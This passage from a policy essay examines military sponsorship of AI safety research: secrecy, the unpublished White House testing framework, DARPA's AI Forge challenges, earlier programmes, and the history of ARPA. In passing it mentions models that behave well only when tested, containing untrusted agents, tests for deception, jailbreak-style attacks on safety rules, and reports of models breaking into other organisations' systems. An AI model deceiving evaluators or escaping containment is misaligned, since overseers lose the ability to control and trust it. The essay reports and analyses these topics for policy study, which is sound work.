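Secrecy makes it harder to find mistakes. In the earlier example of the deception detector, a doctoral student exposed a false success by rewording the test questions. An outside laboratory could have done the same if it had the questions and the software, as it might under the open-source licences that AI Forge prefers. Under a restricted award, only the team and its partners can run such a check, and the need to meet a milestone may discourage them from doing so.

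A published score may not be enough either. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that older tests checked only whether an agent had booked the right flight. An evaluator needs the full record of the agent's steps to see whether it made a serious mistake along the way. If a sponsor releases the score without the record, outsiders can't check the score.

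Restrictions can also delay warnings. Suppose a restricted project finds an attack that makes a commercial language model ignore its safety rules, and the attack also works on models outside the study. DARPA's clause allows the team to share its results with sub-awardees, but the team needs approval before it can warn the companies that make the other models. DARPA may well approve quickly, since it has no obvious interest in leaving American products vulnerable, but the team can't act without approval even if it thinks the matter is urgent.

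If DARPA reviewers approve papers on successful defences more readily than papers on failures, the public record will make military AI look safer than it is. Outside researchers cannot check whether this happens without knowing which papers DARPA refused and why.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian office, shows more plainly what outsiders lose when an evaluator stops publishing. CAISI, a small Commerce Department office that has since changed its name, tests AI models for the government. According to a CNN story carried by KEYT, the White House told CAISI to delete a May 2026 announcement of agreements with three AI companies and to stop communicating with the public. The Wall Street Journal then reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's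 *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In August, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By November they had not resumed, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

CAISI may still be doing good work, and the companies whose models it tests may be fixing the problems it finds. But other researchers can't use its results or criticise its methods, and the pause came in a year when OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Some officials want to route testing through the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Pentagon. The NSA has technical expertise and experience with dangerous software, but much less of a habit of publishing.

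Secrecy also limits whom a project can hire. Classified work generally requires US citizenship, and restricted work can require an export licence for foreign staff. People who want academic careers have reason to avoid results they can't put on a CV. It is hard to say how many safety researchers this deters. C4ISRNET cites figures showing that, among authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, who had studied in China, about 30 per cent still worked there in 2019, 58 per cent in 2022 and 68 per cent in 2025. Most of that rise came before the Pentagon's 2026 measures and has other likely causes, including the growth of China's own AI industry. But of about 100 Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States in 2019, 87 per cent were still there in 2025. The Pentagon depends on people like them, and Gisela Perez Kusakawa of the Asian American Scholar Forum worries that opaque vetting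 will make them feel unwelcome.

### When it is better not to publish

Some safety findings are dangerous to publish. If a researcher discovers a sticker that hides a tank from a deployed recognition system, others could use a paper describing the sticker to hide their own tanks. A method for removing a language model's safeguards could help someone plan a cyberattack. Even a harmless test can lose its value once it is public, because developers may train their models on the questions, deliberately or by accident, and the scores then no longer show what a new model can do.

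Computer security has a long-standing compromise, usually called coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher tells the software's maker about a flaw privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. The June 2026 executive order includes a version of this. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency are to work with industry to set up a voluntary clearinghouse that checks reported flaws and distributes patches.

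Delaying publication until a flaw is fixed works less well when no patch exists. A programmer can often fix a faulty line of code in days, but researchers have spent more than a decade studying small image changes that fool neural networks without finding a complete defence. A team that has to wait for a fix may therefore wait indefinitely. Meanwhile, an adversary can find the same weakness independently, and buyers unaware of it continue to trust the system. Many weaknesses in neural networks are easy to find and hard to repair, whereas secrecy does the most good when a flaw is hard to find and easy to repair.

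A team can often publish part of a finding. It could report that a kind of recognition system can be fooled by stickers and explain how it measured the failure, but leave out the pattern that works on the Army's vehicles. This gives other researchers a reason to look for a defence without giving anyone a finished attack. The team can decide this itself under a fundamental-research award, but DARPA has the final say under a restricted one. DARPA knows more than the team about who might exploit the flaw, but it also has more reason to avoid embarrassment.

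### The unpublished White House framework

In 2026, what to withhold became a public dispute. On 2 June, President Trump ordered several agencies to write, within 60 days, two sets of rules for the most capable AI models. The first is a classified process for measuring how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA has the final say on which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The second is a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before release.

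The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. The White House said in early August that it had finished the framework on time, but then declined to publish it. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, officials went over the framework with invited companies, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

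Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, called the White House's AI framework "secret safety measures", which is a little misleading. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, but the government wrote the framework and no company has to join. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) expected it to cover the terms of government access, such as confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and nondisclosure. These terms matter for safety, but they are mostly rules for handling models during a test, not a secret agreement about how the models should behave.

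Defenders of the secrecy have cited national security and the changing nature of the document, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*. National security is a good reason to keep the cyberattack tests secret, because they could help an attacker, and because a developer could train a model to do badly on them. It is a much weaker reason to hide who may take part or what the government may do with a company's model. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but sees none for hiding how the programme works. A changing document can still be published. The Pentagon has revised its decision matrix for foreign ties every year since 2023 and published each version, even though the matrix deals with espionage. The European Union's AI Act also has public criteria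 for sorting systems by risk, according to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026).

Secrecy has made the framework hard to criticise. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". McGuire fears the rules are too weak and Thierer fears they are too burdensome, but neither can cite a clause. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, adds that when a model does badly in a hidden test, outsiders can't tell whether the fault is in the model or in how the test was run.

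The secrecy could also reduce the amount of testing. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported fears in the industry that companies without a briefing would not volunteer because they knew too little about the process. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported complaints from smaller developers, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A voluntary programme of early testing should try to attract open-source developers, because anyone can download and modify their models after release, and the developers can't recall a model if a later test finds a problem.

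A columnist at Semafor agreed that secret tests would be unacceptable for drugs or cars, but suspected that the government had little to hide because nobody yet knows how to evaluate these models well. If he is right, publication would do the government little harm and would let outside researchers help improve the tests. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

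Later that month, the White House was more open about a different document. On 29 September, Trump and executives from six companies signed a two-page accord, which Trump posted online. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, check those controls internally, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee the work. This accord is also voluntary. In December, the companies agreed to have the internal teams and auditors in place by the end of 2026 and minimum standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

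Anyone can read these commitments and check whether a company has appointed an auditor by the deadline. But the auditor's findings go to the company's board, and the accord doesn't commit the board to publish them.

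## Which safety research military programmes fund

DARPA has described in unusual detail the research it wants to fund through AI Forge, a programme it launched with the NSF on 1 June 2026. Civilian safety researchers work on many of the same problems, such as AI models that behave well only when they detect a test.

### Where AI Forge came from

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a technology programme led by DARPA, with the NSF and CAISI, the government's civilian AI-testing office, as partners. According to *AI Forge*, DARPA's guide for applicants, the plan named three subjects: interpretability research, which tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people; adversarial robustness, which is a system's ability to keep working properly under deliberate attack; and AI control, which in DARPA's usage covers ways to build systems that "reliably execute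 human intent".

In January 2026, DARPA held a workshop to turn these subjects into research problems. Eight leading AI companies attended, along with chief AI officers from more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies. *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), a talk by the programme's manager, also lists the NSF and CAISI's parent agency as participants. Neither list includes university researchers, although universities will do the work.

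The workshop led to fifteen challenges, five in each area. One is to find the cause of a failure that appears only after a long series of steps. Another is to contain an AI agent (a system that takes actions by itself) when its users can't be sure it is trustworthy, and a third is to protect a model when someone may have tampered with its training data. DARPA plans to revise the list every six months.

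DARPA argues that companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate profit. Marge's slides include the line "The market will not solve this organically". The argument is plausible for some of the challenges. For example, few commercial customers need an agent that can work across several levels of classified information without mixing them up. It is weaker for interpretability and for containing agents, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already fund research on both. University teams could still contribute to both areas, because they have no model of their own to sell.

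### What a team gets and what it accepts

In June, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, gave a range of $750,000 to $3 million "or higher" for each project, with up to a year to finish. For the first round, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page by the company that runs the programme's website, gives a maximum of $1.5 million, including overheads, and a period of 12 months. Computing doesn't count towards this maximum. Teams estimate the computing and model credits they need, and the programme supplies them through the cloud. The computing and credits may be worth as much as the money to a university group that can't afford to experiment on the largest models.

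Each university could submit one five-page proposal addressing one challenge, so a university with several good safety groups had to choose between them. A council led by DARPA and co-led by the NSF picks some teams to present their ideas at a "Pitch Day" and then chooses the winners. Each winner signs a subcontract with Riverside Research, a nonprofit that administers the programme, and demonstrates its results to the council at the end. Of the thirteen government sponsors GovSignals lists, eleven are military or intelligence bodies and the other two are the NSF and CAISI.

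The AI companies supply expertise, computing and access to models. In return, according to Marge's chart, they appear to get intellectual property, early software releases, a pool of potential recruits and help with security clearances for their facilities. DARPA also tells them that taking part can "expand national security credibility".

DARPA told universities not to respond in June if they were unwilling to share intellectual property. The first-round rules encourage the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. Teams can use a similarly permissive licence if the government agrees, and they must disclose any earlier intellectual property they bring to the project.

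All work in the first round had to qualify as fundamental research, so teams should be free to publish. But AI Forge has citizenship requirements, which DARPA usually promises not to impose on fundamental research. Only US citizens and permanent residents may be principal investigators or co-principal investigators, though a researcher on an H-1B work visa can be the technical lead. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must also submit forms and identity documents and get approval before taking part in the pitch phase.

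Later rounds could be less open. In June, DARPA asked each university whether it could handle controlled unclassified information and classified research. It also asked those that couldn't sign a subcontract within 30 days which terms usually caused the delay, and gave publication restrictions as an example. DARPA may only have been taking stock of what universities can do, but the answers would also help an agency plan restricted projects.

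AI Forge's total budget is uncertain. The Pentagon gave a figure of $40 million in an October 2026 press release about its new agreement with the NSF, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. The release doesn't state what period the money covers or how the two agencies will divide the cost. The sum is substantial for academic safety research, though very small for the Pentagon, and would pay for 26 projects at the first-round limit.

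Many universities responded to DARPA's June request, which drew nearly 130 replies. By late August, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions, including Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Harvard and the University of California, Berkeley. The first round had closed to applicants by then, and the site showed no active projects or published results.

By late November, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* described a second round with nine challenges and a fourth area, AI assurance, which deals with whether people can justify continuing to trust a system as conditions change. The page still listed a schedule as due on 23 October, a month earlier. It named no funded teams, so for now the programme has to be judged by its aims and conditions.

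### Whose intent, and at what cost to the mission

"Human intent" in DARPA's definition of control usually means the operator's intent. The guide covers two ways a system can fail to follow that intent. Developers may train the system towards a goal that doesn't capture what they wanted, or the system may learn something that works in training but goes badly wrong in a new situation. Both are standard problems in AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. DARPA wants models that detect the limits of their competence and stop for human guidance when the stakes are high.

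Many safety researchers use "AI control" more narrowly, for measures that prevent harm even if a model is working against its users. DARPA includes these measures too. In the challenge on containing agents, it tells researchers to assume that an agent may not be trustworthy, and elsewhere it asks for tests for deception and goal drift. A researcher worried about a future system escaping human control could honestly propose work on several of these challenges.

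The operator's own aims get much less attention. None of the fifteen questions that introduce the challenges mentions civilians, the laws of war or an operator who gives a harmful order. The programme mainly concerns operator safety, although other people will often benefit from it. Erwin Gianchandani of the NSF expects AI Forge to help national security "and, ultimately, all Americans", a group that excludes most people near a battlefield.

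DARPA also asks for containment "without degrading mission effectiveness", and for automatic corrections to a misbehaving agent that don't degrade "mission performance". There's a good practical reason for this condition, since soldiers under fire will switch off a safeguard that slows them down. But taken literally, it excludes safeguards that are worth some loss of performance. Suppose a program makes a surveillance drone wait thirty seconds whenever it can't tell an ambulance from an army truck. Most people would want the wait even though it degrades the mission a little.

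The guide isn't consistent on this point. Stopping to ask for guidance slows a model down, and in the section on containment DARPA accepts trade-offs between security and performance. It suggests requiring approval in advance only for high-stakes actions and checking the others afterwards. A team with a slow but valuable safeguard could probably make its case under that heading, but unlike a team with a fast one, it would have to show that the delay is worth it.

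### GARD and Assured Autonomy

Two earlier DARPA programmes give a better idea of what such research produces. GARD, which DARPA announced in 2019 to protect recognition systems from deception, produced a set of public tools. They include Armory, a platform for testing defences against attacks, and APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches that can make software detect objects that aren't there. IBM researchers extended an existing open-source toolbox, and Google researchers wrote teaching material on how to test a defence properly.

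The programme gave researchers better ways to test whether a defence works, but it did not produce a general guarantee, despite the "guaranteeing" in its name. The tools were valuable because researchers in the field regularly published defences that others soon broke. They work as well for a hospital's scanner software as for a drone.

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, announced in 2017, funded work on vehicles and other machines with learned components. Engineers normally certify an aircraft by showing that its parts behave as specified, which is hard to do for a neural network because nobody wrote its rules by hand. The programme helped pay for tools such as Marabou, developed at Stanford and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and NNV, developed at Vanderbilt. These tools can sometimes prove that a network's output will stay within set limits for every input in a given range.

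Military funding also paid for work on real designs. Researchers at the University of California and Boeing studied an experimental system that used a camera and a neural network to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centreline of a runway. They used software to search for conditions that made the system fail in a flight simulator, and in some of those conditions the aircraft left the runway. The researchers traced the causes, retrained the network and eliminated several of the failures.

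Verification works well here because "stay close to the centreline" is easy to write down and measure. A proof covers only the specified property, and nobody has a comparable formula for "don't mistake a civilian for a combatant".

DARPA is still investing in this approach. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) describes CLARA, a programme that aims to combine machine learning with automated logical reasoning so that people can check a system's conclusions by proof. DARPA expects the resulting components to be useful in both military and commercial systems.

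### Which kinds of safety work fit

A military sponsor will readily fund some kinds of safety research and has almost no reason to fund others. The table separates obstacles that come from the terms of an award, which a sponsor could change, from those that come from its mission, which it mostly can't.

| Kind of work | Fit with military funding | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable reliability | Good | Neither |
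| Open-ended theory | Poor in short programmes, better under basic-research grants | Terms |
| Findings that a system should not be deployed | Mixed | Mission more than terms |
| Limits on the sponsor's own uses | Poor, unless the sponsor sets the limits | Mission and terms |
| Slowing AI development | Very poor, with a possible exception for verifying agreements | Mission |

Military programmes readily fund research on measurable reliability, because the military wants equipment that works and researchers can show progress with a test. GARD, Assured Autonomy and most of AI Forge fall into this category.

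### Open-ended theory

Some safety questions have no obvious test. One is what goals, if any, would lead a very capable system to accept being switched off. Another is whether a system that builds its own successor can be confident that the successor will share its aims. A researcher might spend three years on either question and produce only a clearer definition of the problem.

A military that relies on AI agents has every reason to want them to accept being switched off, so the Pentagon's mission doesn't rule out research on this. The timetable makes it difficult, though. An AI Forge team has 12 months and must finish with a demonstration. Its leader has to spend only a fifth of their time on the project, which would end long before a doctoral student could finish a thesis. DARPA also revises the challenges every six months, so a team's question may no longer be on the list when it applies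 again. Any proposed method for making models steerable must come with "robust tests and indicators", which a team would have to invent before it could show that the method worked.

Basic-research grants allow more time. *All AI News and AI Intelligence*, a news column, reports that the Army Research Office is giving a team led by the University of Maryland $7.5 million over five years to study astrocytes, star-shaped brain cells that AI researchers have largely ignored. The team hopes to find models for future AI in these cells. The grant comes to $1.5 million a year, the same as the limit for an AI Forge project, but it lasts five times as long and its result is much less certain. The project isn't safety work, but it shows that the Pentagon funds speculative science about AI.

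A grant to North Carolina A&T State University is a closer match. HBCU Gameday's *North Carolina A&T receives huge grant from Dept. of War* (2026) reports that the grant provides $10 million over five years and that one of its three research areas is "Trustworthy AI and Cyber Defense". Five years is long enough to change direction after a failure. However, the grant also has to support autonomous systems, quantum computing and student training, and the university plans to expand its capacity for sensitive or classified research. It isn't clear how much of the money will go to questions without an obvious application.

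A theorist who can describe a safety question as basic research has a reasonable chance of getting Pentagon funding if she applies to the right office. The bigger worry is how much of this money will be left if Congress accepts the cut to basic research proposed in the 2027 budget request.

### Findings that a system should not be deployed

DARPA asks for research that could expose failures in AI systems. It wants tests "credible enough" to support decisions about certification and deployment, and ways to estimate the risk of rare catastrophes as well as average performance. Some systems will fail a good test, and a team doing fundamental research can publish those failures.

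The pressure comes from how the sponsor hopes to use the results. DARPA's launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), puts forward the hypothesis that research in these areas can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. A finding that prevents a bad deployment is useful to the Pentagon, but it counts against that hypothesis.

Continual learning means that a system keeps learning from new data while in use, which lets it adapt quickly but also lets an enemy feed it misleading data. DARPA's guide "takes the position that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks" and asks researchers to make it secure. Suppose a team concludes that nobody can yet make it secure enough for a weapon, and that the military should freeze each system's learning before sending it into the field. This could be the most important safety finding in the area. The team could report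 it, and perhaps study it under the challenge on measuring robustness, but it would be hard to win an award with a proposal to test whether DARPA's position is right.

The pressure grows as projects get closer to deployment. In January 2026, the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy that requires the leaders of its main projects to show progress to senior officials every month and put a first version before users within six months. That schedule leaves them little time for a study that might recommend waiting. The funding terms also matter at this stage, because the Pentagon may block publication of a military system's failure rate.

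The Pentagon's operational testing office is a counterexample, though it isn't a research grant. Congress created it in 1983 to report independently on whether weapons work in realistic conditions, and its reports have often displeased the people buying the weapons. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that removed about half its staff. An office like this can report bad news because Congress requires it to, but a university team with a one-year subcontract has no such protection.

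### Limits on the sponsor's uses

A military will pay for limits that it can set itself. AI Forge's second round, for example, includes a challenge called "Enforce Authorized Bounds". An AI Forge containment system could stop an agent from leaking secrets, or stop a drone from entering the airspace around a hospital if a commander set that boundary. Civilians could benefit a great deal from such work, as long as the person who authorises the bounds wants to protect them.

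Research on limits that the operator can't change is much harder to get funded. Suppose a team wants to build a model that refuses to select human targets, whoever gives the order. From DARPA's point of view, this model fails to execute the operator's intent, which is the problem AI Forge exists to solve. The second round also covers how to keep authority over agents "as mission objectives change", and a fixed refusal would stay the same when those objectives changed.

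The licence adds a second obstacle. A team might accept the Pentagon's money for a general control method on the sole condition that nobody use the method in weapons, but neither Apache 2.0 nor any other permissive licence allows that restriction. The open terms that let a civilian laboratory check the team's work also let any army use it, including armies hostile to the United States.

The closest counterexample is DARPA's ASIMOV programme, which funds work on measuring whether a machine could follow ethical rules. It does not fund rules that would bind the armed services that use DARPA's technology.

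### Slowing development

Some safety advocates want AI companies and governments to develop the most capable systems more slowly so that research on controlling them can catch up. No change in award terms would make a slowdown attractive to the Pentagon. The Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* states the aim of extending the American lead in military AI.

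Two countries that agree to limit AI development need a way to verify that the other is complying. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to speed up work on technology that would make such agreements possible between parties that distrust each other. They aren't sure that slowing down would do more good than harm, and they also want to extend the American lead over China, partly to buy time to manage the risks. A defence official who shares these views could also support the research, because being able to check an agreement doesn't commit anyone to signing one.

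From 1959, DARPA, then called ARPA, ran Project Vela, which developed ways to detect nuclear explosions by satellite and seismograph. The work helped make it possible to monitor limits on nuclear testing, and the project paid for a large part of modern seismology. It was easier to justify because the military also wanted to know about Soviet tests for its own reasons. Methods for detecting large AI training runs in other countries would appeal for the same two reasons, but none of AI Forge's challenges in either round covers them.

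### Researchers who welcome the money and researchers who don't

Some people who work on alignment have welcomed AI Forge and shared its call for participants with colleagues. They see it as a way to get alignment research into government and military systems, where mistakes could be especially dangerous. On this view, the Pentagon will use AI whatever academics think, and civilians are better off if that AI is predictable. The programme also offers computing and model access that few universities can match, and anyone can use the results.

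Other researchers refuse military money altogether. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who now warns about the dangers of AI, left Carnegie Mellon for Canada in the 1980s because he was reluctant to take Pentagon funding. The most familiar reason for refusing is opposition to military uses of AI. Researchers who do not object to armed forces as such may also refuse because, if unreliability keeps AI out of some weapons, making AI reliable helps to put it there.

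DARPA would agree with much of that second argument, since it expects the research to speed up adoption. In its guide, DARPA says that better records of how a system was built allow the military to deploy AI "at scale with both speed and confidence". The two sides disagree about what would happen without the research.

Whether safety research leads to new military deployments probably depends on the use. The January strategy includes a project to give the Pentagon's three million military and civilian personnel direct access to leading AI models, at every level of classification. The Pentagon started this without waiting for AI Forge, so for office work, planning and intelligence analysis, safety research is more likely to prevent accidents than to cause new deployments. The objection is stronger for a weapon that must pass certification before it can act without a person's approval. Convincing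 proof of reliability may be all that is keeping such a weapon from being deployed, and a researcher who supplies it shares some responsibility for the consequences.

A researcher deciding whether to apply for military funding could start by considering who would use the work. A method for detecting deception in language models has many uses, most of them civilian, and an open licence lets many people benefit from it. A method for correcting an armed drone in flight without slowing it down has fewer uses, and the Pentagon would be the first to adopt it.

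## How military sponsors have shaped AI research

Military sponsors usually have a list of problems they want solved. When many researchers applying for funding choose projects from the same list, the sponsor can change what a whole field works on. This influence over which questions researchers study is called agenda-shaping. It differs from interference with results, in which a sponsor presses a team to alter, hide or misreport what it found.

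A military sponsor can shape research without interfering with the results. Suppose DARPA pays twenty teams to help drones recognise vehicles, and every team reports its results honestly, including the failures. Some of those teams would otherwise have spent those several years studying something else. Checking each paper for bias wouldn't reveal this effect, because the funding changed which papers were written.

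All funders shape research agendas, and this isn't always harmful. A sponsor can draw people to a neglected problem, as DARPA hopes to do for safety through AI Forge. It is hard to tell how often sponsors succeed.

### How a sponsor influences the choice of work

A sponsor shapes research by choosing a problem and by how it words the call for proposals. If the Army asks for ways to make a drone's camera more accurate, it will get better cameras and training methods. If it instead asks for ways to tell when the camera is wrong, it will attract people who study uncertainty, and some of their methods may also be useful in hospitals.

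The NSF sends proposals to outside scientists for peer review, whereas DARPA has long relied on its own programme managers to choose which projects to fund. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing, a manager in DARPA's computing office in the 1960s usually needed the approval of only two superiors. The agency could therefore back an unfashionable idea quickly, but its decisions depended heavily on a few people's opinions about a field.

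Once the work is under way, the sponsor can set a benchmark, which is a test that uses the same data and scoring method for every team. Teams outside the programme often adopt the test too, because a good score is an easy way to impress reviewers, so the benchmark can influence researchers the sponsor never funded.

The need to renew funding adds to the pressure, since a laboratory that hires staff on a three-year award needs another award in the fourth year to keep them. Applicants also adjust their ideas before they apply, so a sponsor may change the direction of even a team it rejects.

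### The wording of Pentagon calls

*Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) studies how the Pentagon describes the AI research it wants. It starts with 46,175 calls for proposals from the US government's grants website and keeps the 9,292 from the Pentagon. Discarding files that weren't PDFs left 7,187 documents, issued between late 2007 and late 2023.

They used software to choose which documents to read closely, and based their findings on that reading rather than on counts. They built a searchable database and grouped calls whose titles differed by only a few characters, so they could follow a recurring programme from year to year. They also ran a topic model, a statistical method that sorts text into themes by finding words that tend to appear together, and settled on 40 themes.

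Some researchers who wouldn't work on weapons will accept military money for basic research because, they say, such research has no particular use. Widder and colleagues argue that the Pentagon's funding calls make the distinction between basic research and weapons work much weaker than it seems. In its 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, for example, the Pentagon invites "blue sky" research but requires it to relate to long-term national security needs. It also suggests that neuroscience could help connect soldiers with future AI agents. In another call, the Army Research Office told historically Black colleges and universities that research on laser-based remote sensing could support artillery targeting.

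The fellowship's national security condition is weak evidence that military sponsors steer research, because the Pentagon's definition of basic research openly includes that condition. The artillery example is stronger evidence, since it gives applicants a specific military use to tailor their applications to.

The researchers also followed three series of basic-research calls over several years. They noticed that officials often praised a method, then presented one of its limitations as a reason to fund more research, a pattern they call "one small problem". In a 2011 call, officials wrote that game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, described "emotionless geniuses" better than ordinary people. In a 2021 call, officials praised reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, for its success at chess and Go, but doubted whether it would work on practical problems.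 The researchers think this pattern justifies past spending and directs the next round towards military conditions.

Over time, funding calls on other subjects began to include AI. In 2016, the fellowship's neuroscience topic included brain-machine interfaces to help people recover from traumatic brain injuries. In later versions, the interfaces were meant to integrate soldiers with AI systems, and much of the topic was about drawing ideas for AI from the brain. Neuroscientists who wanted to study recovery from injury therefore had less reason to apply.

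The "one small problem" pattern may not be specific to the military. A funder calling for cancer research would probably also praise a promising drug, describe its limits and ask for something better. Showing that the Pentagon uses the pattern differently would require comparing its calls with civilian ones. Widder and colleagues didn't make this comparison, though it is feasible because the original 46,175 documents came from across the government.

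They also searched DARPA's calls for the term "AI" and examined 101 results from 2010 to 2023. In one call from 2022, DARPA described trust as key to the Pentagon's adoption of autonomous systems. Research on whether a system deserves trust is safety work by most definitions. DARPA wanted it, as it did in AI Forge, so that soldiers and commanders would use the systems more.

The study's main limitation is that it relies on funding calls, which describe what a sponsor hopes to fund but not who won, what the winners did or what they would have done without the money. Widder and colleagues acknowledge that a study of awards would deepen their work, and they describe their examples as indicative. They also don't report what share of basic-research calls mention a battlefield. Their evidence shows that the Pentagon tries to steer researchers, but not how many change course. The history of particular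 programmes gives some idea of how many do.

### ARPA's open-ended money and the Mansfield Amendment

In 1962, ARPA (DARPA's name until 1972) set up an office for computing research under J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist who wanted people to work with computers interactively. Licklider argued that AI was a key to better command-and-control systems, but he asked researchers for very little that was specifically military. At MIT, for instance, ARPA funded Project MAC, which developed ways for many people to share one computer. About a third of the project's $2.3 million annual budget went to AI, with few specific objectives. According to the National Research Council, for the first ten to fifteen years leading AI researchers could regard their work as essentially free of immediate applications.

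Without ARPA's money, AI research would probably have grown more slowly. The 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where researchers tried to set an agenda for the field, ran largely on $7,500 from the Rockefeller Foundation. IBM also supported early work, but around 1960 an internal IBM report argued strongly against broad support for AI, so ARPA arrived just as an obvious private sponsor was losing interest.

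ARPA's effect on the direction of research is less clear. The Air Force and the Navy were already paying for Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's programs that proved theorems and solved puzzles, and ARPA let people continue in much the same way. ARPA had more influence on where the research took place. It concentrated its money on MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), and it preferred large teams to individuals. There weren't enough jobs at these centres for all their graduates, many of whom took the methods elsewhere and applied them to civilian problems.

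In November 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Pentagon's research money for fiscal year 1970 to projects with a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Senator Mike Mansfield later asked for a review of how the Pentagon was applying the rule, which led to GAO's *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*.

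Congress acted partly out of concern that the military dominated university science. As a result, the Pentagon transferred several of its basic computing programmes to the NSF, and the research it kept became more applied. By the early 1970s, applied research made up more than half of the ARPA computing office's budget. AI researchers faced more demands for interim reports and tangible results.

The amendment was one of several causes. Lawrence Roberts, who took over the computing office in 1969, gave AI its own formal programme and budget line, which exposed it to more scrutiny. The war was also reducing research budgets. In 1973, the British mathematician James Lighthill wrote a very sceptical report on AI, and a Pentagon panel then raised some of the same questions. DARPA moved money out of robotics, which hurt SRI badly. Heilmeier, who came from industry and became DARPA's director in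 1975, wanted applications. Experts disagree about how much each cause mattered. Saul Amarel, who later ran DARPA's computing office, said the Lighthill report "didn't affect this country".

Some programme managers thought the amendment would only require them to rewrite project descriptions to put more emphasis on applications, and the National Research Council thinks they were often right. AI funding to MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon barely fell. The amendment was short-lived, but the Council believes the political mood behind it made sponsors less patient long afterwards.

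### Speech Understanding Research

In 1971, Roberts started the Speech Understanding Research programme, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He wanted a computer that could follow continuous speech from anyone, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. His advisers, who included Newell and Licklider, persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. ARPA committed $3 million a year for five years, and Roberts planned another five-year project to follow.

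At the end of the programme, Carnegie Mellon's HARPY came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them. But DARPA and the research teams hadn't fully specified the tests at the start, and they disagreed over how to judge the results. Some DARPA managers decided the programme had failed, and the agency cancelled the second five years. Licklider thought the programme had met its main objectives but hadn't produced an impressive enough demonstration.

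DARPA's speech programme pushed researchers towards continuous speech and paid for ideas that outlasted it. One was the "blackboard", a common data store through which separate parts of a program share results. But research on speech recognition didn't depend on DARPA. Bell Laboratories had built systems that recognised spoken digits in the 1950s, and IBM continued to work on continuous speech after DARPA withdrew. DARPA didn't return to speech research on a large scale until 1984.

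This gap is useful evidence because it shows that the field continued without DARPA, its main military sponsor. During those years, researchers at IBM made important progress on statistical methods, which estimate which words are likely to follow one another. The field might have reached the same place without DARPA, perhaps sooner, but this progress doesn't prove it.

Military money helped create the conditions in which a purely statistical approach to speech recognition developed, although DARPA hadn't asked for one. As graduate students, James and Janet Baker moved to Carnegie Mellon because it had the speech experts and computers they needed, largely thanks to the DARPA programme. Most of their colleagues were trying to give computers knowledge about grammar and context, but the Bakers relied on statistics alone, and their system soon did better. They went to IBM in 1975 and later founded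 Dragon Systems, which sold one of the first successful dictation programs. The National Research Council notes that two researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which works for the Pentagon, received credit for introducing the mathematics behind the Bakers' approach.

### Strategic Computing

DARPA announced its Strategic Computing programme in 1983 and planned to spend $1 billion on it over ten years. DARPA asked for three applications: a computer assistant for Air Force pilots, a self-driving vehicle for the Army and a battle management system for the Navy. It hoped these goals would speed up research on vision, speech and expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists) and persuade the armed services to adopt the results.

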